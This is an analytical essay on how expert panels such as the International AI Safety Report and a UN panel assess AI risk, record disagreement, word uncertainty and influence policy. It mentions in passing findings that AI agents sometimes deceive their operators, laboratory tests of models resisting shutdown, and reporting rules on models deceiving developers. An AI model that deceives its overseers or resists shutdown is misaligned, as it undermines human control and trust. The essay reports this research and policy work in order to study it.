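If a single expert is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 40 independent experts would typically be off by about 1.6 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be off by about 4.7 points, and adding 60 experts would reduce that only to 4.6. Halving the correlation would help far more, because it would make the original 40 as accurate as 8.2 independent experts instead of 4.5. An organiser who wants a more reliable panel should therefore look for people who work from different evidence before looking for more people.

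The same arithmetic applies to agreement between reports. Two panels of 40, each with a correlation of 0.2 among its members, together count as about 9.1 independent experts if the panels make their errors independently. If members of different panels are as closely correlated as members of the same one, all 80 people count as about 4.8, so the second panel adds almost nothing. The UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, with their overlapping membership, must lie between these extremes.

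Nobody has measured *r* for AI experts, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that all experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is never quite true. It deals with errors, not opinions, so 40 people who all give the right answer agree perfectly without sharing any mistake. It also leaves out the main benefit of meeting, which is that somebody may spot an error and talk the others out of it. Discussion can therefore make a group's views both more accurate and more alike. Still, the calculation rules out treating "over 100 experts" as much better evidence than "40 experts" without knowing how they came to their views.

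### What drops out on the way to agreement

A group can reach consensus by leaving out whatever its members cannot agree on. The best-known complaint about this comes from climate science. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) discussed how the IPCC's fourth assessment report, published the same year, had handled sea level. The IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, depending on emissions, but this range excluded any future rapid changes in ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites and field measurements had shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the IPCC wrote of such changes that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

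The IPCC stated the exclusion beside the numbers, so the report was accurate. But people repeat numbers more readily than the conditions attached to them. The previous report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, and a coastal planner comparing only the upper figures would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when the new report had left out the part its authors understood least. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the drive for consensus often has this result. Now that the IPCC had established the basic facts of climate change, they wrote, policymakers also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that consensus can exclude or play down. They wanted the IPCC to give observations, evidence from past climates and theory as much weight as computer models, and to consider including individual experts' judgements where models fell short.

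Bommasani admires the IPCC's process in other respects but accepts the criticism, and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that published only what its members could agree to quantify would say much about fraud and deepfakes but very little about loss of control.

So far the AI reports have mostly avoided this mistake, but they risk the opposite one, which is to reach agreement by making a statement so broad that nobody objects to it. In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that advances in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. These statements include the extremes, as Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted, but they also fit almost any future, so a sceptic and an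 alarmist can both sign them without conceding anything. A planner learns from them that the experts disagree, but gets no help deciding how much to spend on each possibility.

### How AI reports record disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* began with separate rules for disagreement within its author team and disagreement in the wider field. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out these rules. Reports should state clearly where expert consensus exists and acknowledge where and why the wider community disagrees. Within the project, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members who still disagree after seeing a near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

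Only panel members have the right to record an objection. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, whose views on AI risk are far apart, were both senior advisers to the January 2025 edition, so neither had that right. The formal record can therefore include a government nominee's dissent but omit a dispute between two of the best-known researchers on the project.

In the interim report of May 2024, one member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used this right. Both notes on the page headed "Differing views" in Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, are Seoighe's. The first called the report's general tone "excessively negative". The report did state that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could undermine the report's impact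 on policymakers. The worry was that a gloomy text would persuade less well, because readers who think nothing can help have little reason to act. Seoighe did not accuse the writers of getting a fact wrong or of misleading anybody.

In the second note, on scope, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover human rights assessments, whose absence Seoighe called a significant omission. Readers could learn from this dissent which topics to look up elsewhere. The note may also reflect more than one person's views, since Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) reports that Seoighe later described the role as that of a conduit to Ireland's AI experts.

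In the next edition, Bengio wrote that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stressed that people's choices would determine AI's future. The interim report had already made a similar point about choices, so it is hard to know whether Seoighe's note led to these statements. Either way, readers can check the next edition against a published objection.

The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions show no chapter of differing views. The written procedures covered only the interim report and the January 2025 edition, although the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still mentioned the option of noting dissent when officials last updated it in July 2025. The chapter may be missing because the writers met the panel's objections, because members chose not to insist, or because any remaining objections went into footnotes. Its absence therefore doesn't show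 that the members all agreed.

The reports say much more about disagreement in the wider field. On loss of control, for example, Bengio reported in 2024 a broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, and said that experts disagreed about how plausible such scenarios were, when they might occur and how hard they would be to prevent. The interim report also explained that people often differ about AI risks because they have different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those steps will work. This explanation is more useful than a statement that experts disagree, because readers can see what evidence would change each side's mind.

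The 2025 edition goes further by making its claim conditional on the speed of progress. If progress is extremely rapid, Bengio writes, nobody can rule out that AI will develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within the next several years. Otherwise, such capabilities are unlikely to appear in that time. People who expect slow progress and people who expect rapid progress can agree on both statements, and a government can then watch how fast progress is.

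According to the same edition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe. It doesn't give the number of experts in each group, so a reader cannot tell whether the groups are of similar size or whether one of them consists of three people. Without numbers, this kind of summary can make a fringe view look like half the field, or hide that a view has become the majority one. Phrases such as "broad consensus" have the same problem when nobody says who was asked.

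A claim of consensus also needs a date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still held that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, the UN Panel announced alongside its brief on the Hugging Face breach that key risk factors for loss of control had come together that year. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since risk factors can come together without anyone losing control for good. But an official who quoted the February statement in October as the expert consensus would have been quoting a judgement about older systems.

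Smaller bodies sometimes record more precisely which statements were agreed on and by whom. The AI Security Institute did this issue by issue in its report on an AI evaluation network's meeting in San Diego. The participants agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but how to do so remained an open question. They could not agree on how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be.

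Voting would be another way to show the extent of agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an Advisory Council aim for consensus on the final report but settle for a two-thirds majority if necessary, with dissenting opinions noted. Voting also stops one stubborn member from holding up a text. But the vote count measures support for the text as a whole, and if members vote for political reasons, readers can learn little about the evidence from it.

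### Whether a young field should seek consensus

Bommasani argues that AI researchers should work towards agreement, and that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, should organise the effort. The argument is that governments are already making decisions that depend on unsettled scientific questions, which officials will have to answer alone if scientists do not settle them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which evaluations qualify. An executive order under President Biden imposed reporting duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them well, others think computing power is a poor stand-in for risk, and others would combine it with different measures.

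More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so the conference can draw on a far wider group than any appointed panel. Bommasani proposes trying a standing working group, a special track for papers that aim to build consensus, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The conference's close ties to the AI industry are a difficulty because companies have a stake in the answers, but Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those NeurIPS uses for reviewing papers could manage it.

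Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's work brought them together. Researchers who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example. Experts differ over how dangerous it is to release AI models openly, but many agree that the right measure is the additional risk compared with what people could already do.

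Critics of consensus-seeking can answer that a young field gains more from publishing its disagreements. Its evidence is thin and changes every few months, and researchers who have publicly signed a negotiated position may be slow to abandon it. Governments also need to know where experts disagree. If half the experts expect a risk to arrive within five years and half expect it never to arrive, the sensible policy is probably one that works tolerably in both cases, and a compromise estimate of 20 years would hide the reason for choosing it. Beatty's geneticists and the IPCC's sea-level figures both show how much can be lost when a group feels it must present a single view.

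Publishing disagreement has drawbacks. Opponents of regulation can use it to argue for delay. Also, if assessors list views without indicating how many people hold them or how good their evidence is, readers have to weigh the views themselves, which is the assessors' job.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different questions. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities is valuable even if the choice of test is partly arbitrary, since results are easier to compare when everybody uses the same test. Agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 has no such benefit, and pushing experts towards a single answer loses information, because the spread of their opinions is part of the finding.

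Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to build consensus may fragment the field. But separate panels are less likely to share the same errors, so two that reach the same answer provide much better evidence than one large panel. Merging them would make the field look more united, but its agreement would be less informative.

Bommasani's plan to survey people before and after each debate would help with this. Answers given before the debate are closer to independent judgements, and comparing them with the later answers shows how far people moved. A panel could easily do the same. Its members would write down their estimates privately before the first meeting, and the panel would publish the spread, without names, next to the final agreed text. If 40 members started far apart and ended close together, readers could then ask which argument had persuaded them.

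## Whether reports change beliefs and policy

People who present experts as united usually assume that agreement persuades readers. Psychologists have tested this assumption most thoroughly for climate change, often with the single statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. There are good reasons to expect this statement to work. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* explains that people with no particular wish to study a question tend to use expert agreement as a shortcut, and that they prefer the combined judgement of several experts to the opinion of one.

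### One sentence about 97 per cent

The best-known account of how the sentence works is the gateway belief model. According to this model, a reader who learns that scientists agree first raises their estimate of the consensus. This makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for public action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model in an experiment with 1,104 Americans and reported that the data supported it.

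Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group identity shapes views of risk, reanalysed the data in 2017 and was not convinced. He argued that the most important comparison was between people who had seen the message and people who had not, and these groups barely differed in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. The original authors rejected the criticism and later reported the same chain of effects in a sample of more than 6,000 Americans.

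Much of the dispute is about what such an experiment can prove. The researchers randomly assign who reads the message, so if readers then give a higher estimate of the consensus, the message caused it. But the estimates themselves aren't randomly assigned, and people who already worry about the climate may find the 97 per cent figure easier to accept. Worry and perceived consensus would then be correlated even if raising one did nothing to the other. The later steps of the gateway model therefore rest partly on correlation, and the safest test is to compare readers and non-readers directly on each outcome.

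*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compared two consensus messages with a control text among 10,527 people on six continents. About a third read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a third read the control text, and the rest read the 97 per cent message plus the finding that 88 per cent of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. Before reading, participants underestimated the 97 per cent consensus by 12 percentage points on average.

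The table gives the effects of the 97 per cent message as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of answers within a group). The last column converts each effect to a percentile, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A percentile of 50 would mean the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95 per cent interval | Share of the control group below the average reader of the message |
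|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

So people learned what scientists think, but their own views changed very little, and their politics hardly at all. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, similarly found a substantial effect on perceived consensus and effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation on beliefs and worry.

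Defenders of the gateway model can reply that a causal chain should produce only small effects at its far end. The effect on belief in human causation is about a fifth of the effect on perceived consensus (0.10 against 0.47). If a fifth of that passed on to policy support, the final effect would be 0.02, which is the observed figure. But an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and this one had about 3,500. Its results therefore can't be used to distinguish a very weak effect on policy support from none, though the distinction matters little to somebody deciding whether a consensus message is worth using.

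The updated message raised readers' estimates of how many experts see a crisis and made them more confident in those estimates, but they were no more worried or supportive of action than readers of the simpler message. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants had little to learn because they already had a fairly accurate idea of the 88 per cent figure. They also suggest that 88 per cent may not be high enough to persuade, since earlier studies found that even a little visible dissent among scientists weakens a consensus message.

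The results do show that consensus messages reached people who didn't already agree with them. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. However, the participants were volunteers recruited online, and two-thirds had a degree, so the averages may not hold for whole populations.

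Other people can undo the effect of a message. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* lists experiments in which participants lowered their estimate of the consensus after reading material from sceptical organisations, reading news stories that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or watching a video about a supposed climate conspiracy. An assessment's claim that scientists agree has to compete with such material.

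### Why AI may be different

An equivalent message about AI would need a number, and it is hard to say what that should be. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises research in which AI researchers as a group assign non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. No statement about AI catastrophe has anything close to 97 per cent agreement. The number would also depend on who was asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and treated safety researchers, academics and industry professionals as separate groups, because a main purpose was to find out where their views diverge.

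If an 88 per cent majority is too small to change anyone's mind, authors who want to persuade have a reason to look for statements that nearly everyone accepts. On AI, those statements tend to be broad, such as the forecast that progress could be slow or fast, and a minister can learn little from them about the size of the risk.

The public also starts with different beliefs about AI than about climate change. Most people underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change, so an accurate message about it pushes them towards more concern. But in one comparison, which *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also cites, American voters thought AI's risks to society as a whole were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. An accurate message about expert opinion might therefore make some people less worried. Whether that counts as a success depends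 on whether the author wants readers to hold correct beliefs or to press for regulation.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on AI risk, though it tests the effect of hearing arguments rather than of hearing how many experts hold a view. It compares what people thought before and after a moderated conversation at Harvard. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent rated the risk higher afterwards and none rated it lower. The few experts in the audience tended to lower their ratings, possibly because they were more interested in the reassuring arguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may pick up human values.

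These shifts are large compared with the climate results, but the audience was unusual. After the event, 96 per cent of attendees agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll and about 40 per cent in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI catastrophe are probably more willing than most to take it seriously. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending the event, or show whether the changes lasted. The results do suggest that two hours of discussion can change views more than a sentence in a summary can, at least among people new to the subject.

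### How officials take in evidence

Assessments are intended for officials, whom researchers have studied far less than the public. The most useful experiments come from development economics, where governments regularly receive studies of what works.

In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of programme evaluations and measured how much these participants' beliefs changed. Participants gave more weight to results that were better than expected than to results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, a bias economists call variance neglect.

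A small calculation shows why variance neglect matters. Suppose an official expects a road-safety programme to have no effect on accidents but is unsure, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A study then finds that the programme cuts accidents by 10 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the official should move towards the study's result by the fraction

prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the study's estimate)

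If the study's margin of error is also 5 points (one standard deviation), the fraction is 25/(25 + 25), or a half, and the official should expect a cut of 5 per cent. If the margin is 15 points, the fraction is 25/(25 + 225), or a tenth, and the official should expect a cut of only 1 per cent. An official who ignores the margin will change their estimate by the same amount in both cases, and so will overreact to the weaker study.

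AI assessments combine very uneven evidence, such as a large randomised trial of breast screening in one chapter and a laboratory test of whether a model resists being shut down in another. Careful authors state how uncertain each finding is. If their readers are like the people Vivalt and Coville studied, some of that care is wasted, because a reader may take in the finding and forget the hedge. People also have trouble interpreting words such as "likely".

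The Brazilian evidence is more encouraging. Jonas Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), ran experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them. They also valued studies with larger samples more highly, which suggests they were not completely indifferent to uncertainty. But an official who prefers the larger of two studies might still fail to discount a small one when it is the only one available.

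In a second experiment, the team told some mayors about research on reminder letters, a cheap way to get more taxpayers to pay on time. This information alone made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

Reminder letters are close to a best case, however. A mayor can adopt them without a new law, they cost little, and they bring in extra revenue within the mayor's own term. A government that learns AI agents sometimes deceive their operators has no such ready-made measure to adopt, and acting on the finding may mean confronting powerful companies. The two big AI assessments don't recommend measures, and a mayor who heard only that many taxpayers forget to pay might have been interested but done nothing.

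### Citation, justification and changed decisions

A report has changed a decision only if the law, budget or negotiating position would have been different without it. Organisers of assessments often cite mentions by officials as evidence of influence, but these prove very little. A minister may cite a report because a speechwriter found a good line in it, or to defend a policy that was going ahead anyway. In the second case, the report may help the policy survive, but it did not produce the policy.

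Nobody can observe what would have happened without a report, but the order of events can help show whether it affected policy. If a proposal existed before the report, the report didn't create it. If a draft law gained a new provision soon after publication, and those who wrote the provision credited the report, then the report plausibly changed a decision.

The clearest case is in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and asked a group of academics to advise on what should replace it. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, mainly to protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster. In July, he added requirements for the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, in line with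 the academics' emphasis on transparency. Newsom signed the bill in September. The law's opening findings credit the group by name.

The timing is consistent with the report having influenced the change, and the people who made the change named the report as a reason. But the report also served partly as justification. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and a report Newsom had commissioned was a good guide to what he might sign. Several companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law partly made an existing practice compulsory. The legislators also followed the report selectively. The academics had stressed the value of assessment by outside parties, but the final law doesn't require independent audits.

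The *International AI Safety Report* may have indirectly influenced SB 53. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a discussion among policy specialists, the law's incident-reporting rules draw on both that report and the California report. The rules cover four kinds of incident, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase the risk of catastrophe. Bommasani also carried ideas between the two reports, as a writer of the international one and a lead writer of the Californian one.

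People also link the *International AI Safety Report* to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's 2025 edition, was a vice-chair. The drafters therefore probably knew the report well, but its contribution is almost impossible to isolate, because both men would have brought their knowledge to the code even without the report. Some of the code's concerns are also older than the report. The AI Act, whose text negotiators settled before the interim report came out in May 2024, already mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control.

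Participants in the same discussion told Tanner and colleagues that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks now appears in Chinese AI law and is driving work to track such risks. Adopting these categories goes further than citing the report, because officials who must count incidents under "malfunctions" will start looking for them. But the participants were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without further evidence.

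### What governments said about the UN report

Governments first discussed the UN Panel's preliminary report on 19 June 2026, twelve days before they could read it. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, therefore records what they hoped to find. India wanted equal attention to the opportunities. Russia was concerned that a few states held most of the infrastructure, and Nepal and the United Arab Emirates raised AI's energy use. South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and France urged the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked whether to expect "concrete and actionable recommendations". India endorsed that statement and then warned the Panel against prescribing policy.

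No delegation named a decision that was waiting for the report. Most seemed to want authoritative support for concerns they already had, as one would expect if they planned to use the report as justification. No American delegate spoke. Ressa mentioned one clear case of a report being used, by the Panel itself, which had relied on the *International AI Safety Report* for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks.

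At the launch on 1 July, Guterres told governments "do not wait". Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, went further, describing the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The report had no outside review before publication, which is hard to reconcile with "independently verified". Gill's claim that its findings were impossible to set aside was tested within a week.

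On 6 July the Panel presented its findings to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and heads of state and government then began their speeches. The first five speakers were from Estonia, El Salvador, Georgia, Libya and Luxembourg. According to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Setting the Scene*, only Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, mentioned the report. He thanked the Panel and said that its work would help leaders make the right choices. The other four had probably brought prepared texts, and five days is little time to rewrite a president's speech, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought of the science.

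Guterres, by contrast, built a speech around the report. Guterres said the science carried three warnings, about speed, power and truth, and then set out four priorities for action. Some of these were older than the report. Guterres had launched the initiative asking AI companies to disclose their environmental footprint about two weeks earlier, before the Panel published anything. The call to ban autonomous weapons can't have come from the report either, because the Assembly had excluded military AI from the Panel's remit. The new pledge on child safety is more likely to have come from it, since the Panel had documented harms to children, but the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online three weeks before the speech.

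The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, told the meeting that the Panel's findings had "already made an important contribution to this Dialogue" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), but he didn't name a European rule or budget that they had affected. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes in the co-chairs' later summary of the discussions included the divide between rich and poor countries, investment in capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Delegates had raised all of these in June, before they saw the report.

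### The case that uptake has been slight

A sceptic would doubt that reports change policy, starting with the governments that matter most. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the American government opposed any multilateral governance of AI when the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025. It later voted against the Panel. In June 2026, four months after the latest *International AI Safety Report*, President Trump signed an order that expressly rules out mandatory licensing and gives the federal government early access to some frontier models if developers volunteer it. The European Union praised the Panel in the same summer that it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

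Neither decision contradicts a finding in the assessments, whose authors recommended nothing. But neither shows any sign that the assessments changed anyone's mind.

Events seem to have had more effect than reports, and in at least one case an event influenced the report itself. Around the time of the launch, the American government had just lifted its hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, about as direct an intervention as any government had made. At the briefing, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine such models before release. Bengio replied that issues like these had guided the Panel's choice of what to investigate, according to the United Nations transcript.

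Another reporter said that thirty years ago the IPCC had also mainly explained the science, "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since started giving governments recommendations. The reporter asked whether the Panel was limiting itself by giving none. Bengio answered that the Dialogue existed to turn evidence into policy, and that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence. This is a good reason for the Panel to stay out of policy, but it doesn't address the worry that policymakers won't use the evidence.

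The sceptic's case is weaker on timing, because the UN report is five months old and most laws take years. A report's categories or its definition of an incident can also shape decisions long after people have forgotten the source. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought that different forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the two big reports. Several also credited the Panel with moving the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. A report can also remove an excuse for inaction. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, and a future inquiry or parliament may hold governments to that.

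The available documents, though, suggest a changed decision only in California. The state's report differed from the international ones in ways that recall the case of the Brazilian mayors. The governor had requested it, a bill was already under consideration, and the authors favoured specific measures that a legislature could enact.

There is little evidence that exaggerating a risk makes a report more influential. Adding the word "crisis" to a climate message brought no benefit, and the reports that influenced officials in Brazil and California did so because they were usable. Authors who feel ignored may still be tempted to exaggerate. Ressa complained at the launch that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder voices. Overstating a risk makes an assessment less reliable, however, and may do very little to change policy.

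## Words for uncertainty

A single word can make a risk look larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. A minister who reads only that AI "may" cause a disaster can't tell how likely it is. The IPCC tries to prevent this with calibrated uncertainty language, a fixed set of terms for likelihood and confidence, each with a published definition.

### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The IPCC kept them unchanged for its sixth assessment. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an event or outcome:

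| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. But under the guidance, authors should choose the most informative wording, so "likely" usually means they could not justify "very likely". If they know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, they should preferably print the figures instead.

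The confidence scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, and combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could turn the same pair of ratings into different levels. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report the two ratings without assigning a level. The chapter should always contain a "traceable account" of how they reached their judgement.

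The IPCC needs both scales because people can give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. A fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads, and anybody can say so with very high confidence. A doctor who knows nothing about a new drug might also say that it is about as likely as not to work, but Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use the phrase to express a lack of knowledge.

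*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a finding about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. The IPCC judged it "very unlikely", with "high confidence", that these currents would collapse or change abruptly this century under the scenarios it considered. To make this judgement, the IPCC had to specify a period and a set of conditions, then choose an upper limit on the probability. "Very unlikely" means a chance of 10 per cent or less, whereas "unlikely" would have allowed up to 33 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1 per cent. The confidence rating indicates that the evidence and agreement behind the judgement are strong, although under the IPCC's guidance a likelihood term already implies that.

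A coastal planner can use this finding, because a chance of up to one in ten may be enough to justify some precautions. If new research put the chance at 20 per cent, readers could see that the IPCC had been wrong.

### How authors use the scales

IPCC authors apply the system unevenly. In the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71 per cent of the likelihood terms. That chapter also had 42 per cent of the report's authors with a background in the physical-science working group, whose models produce numbers. Authors who assess research on land use or social impacts often have no probabilities to report, so they rely on confidence terms. In the summaries of the three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence terms made up between 79 and 99 per cent of the uncertainty language.

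Differences in the evidence can justify much of this. The authors' disagreement about what the scales mean is harder to justify. Some treat "very likely" and "very high confidence" as equivalent. Others use likelihood terms to report what a model produced and confidence terms to report how far they trust the model, so they can call a result "very likely" even when they doubt the model.

In interviews, authors blamed a lack of time and training. Some said their teams had added the terms late, once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's executive summary. Adding a rating to a finished sentence does little to make its claim more careful. The summary also tended to leave out low-certainty findings from the chapters.

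Kause and colleagues asked contributors to the IPCC's sixth assessment what range of probabilities they associated with its terms for uncertainty. For "likely" with "high confidence", only half of the answers fell within the official range. For "likely" with "medium confidence", 18 per cent did. The experts gave wider ranges when the stated confidence was lower, although "likely" has the same definition in both cases. The test was strict, because both ends of an answer had to lie within the official range, and some of the experts may have been new to the IPCC. Even so, ministers will probably also struggle with terms that the experts themselves interpret differently.

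### How readers take the words

The best evidence on how readers interpret these words comes from the psychologist David Budescu and several co-authors. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

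| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50 per cent than intended. Without numbers in the text, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70 per cent. Printing the numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. Access to the table alone helped less.

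Some of the confusion over the negative terms may come from the sentences themselves. To get enough examples, the researchers reworded several positive statements in negative form. One of the results said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent, a double negative that anyone might misread. This doesn't explain the confusion over "very likely", because those sentences were straightforward.

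*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the exercise with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the statements as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC authors intended, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Fordham University reported that most participants put one "very likely" finding, on heat waves and heavy rain, at around 70 per cent. Printing numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made readings more similar across languages.

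*Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, reports that Chinese readers' interpretations of probability words departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, and varied more. This matters for a body like the UN Panel, which publishes its executive summary in six languages. Readers of an Arabic or Chinese edition can take "likely" to mean a different probability even when the word is translated correctly.

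Because readers take likelihood words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than experts intend, they underestimate dangers that experts consider nearly certain and overestimate those that experts consider remote. If an AI panel called a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a 2 per cent chance, many officials might think the chance was one in three. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be.

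Budescu also wants the IPCC to move its thresholds closer to ordinary usage, because its definitions of "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower than most people's. He wants report authors to narrow the printed range where the evidence allows, so that one finding could be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates.

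### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Authors who want readers to believe them might fear that a range looks weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some readers saw a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others saw the figure with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

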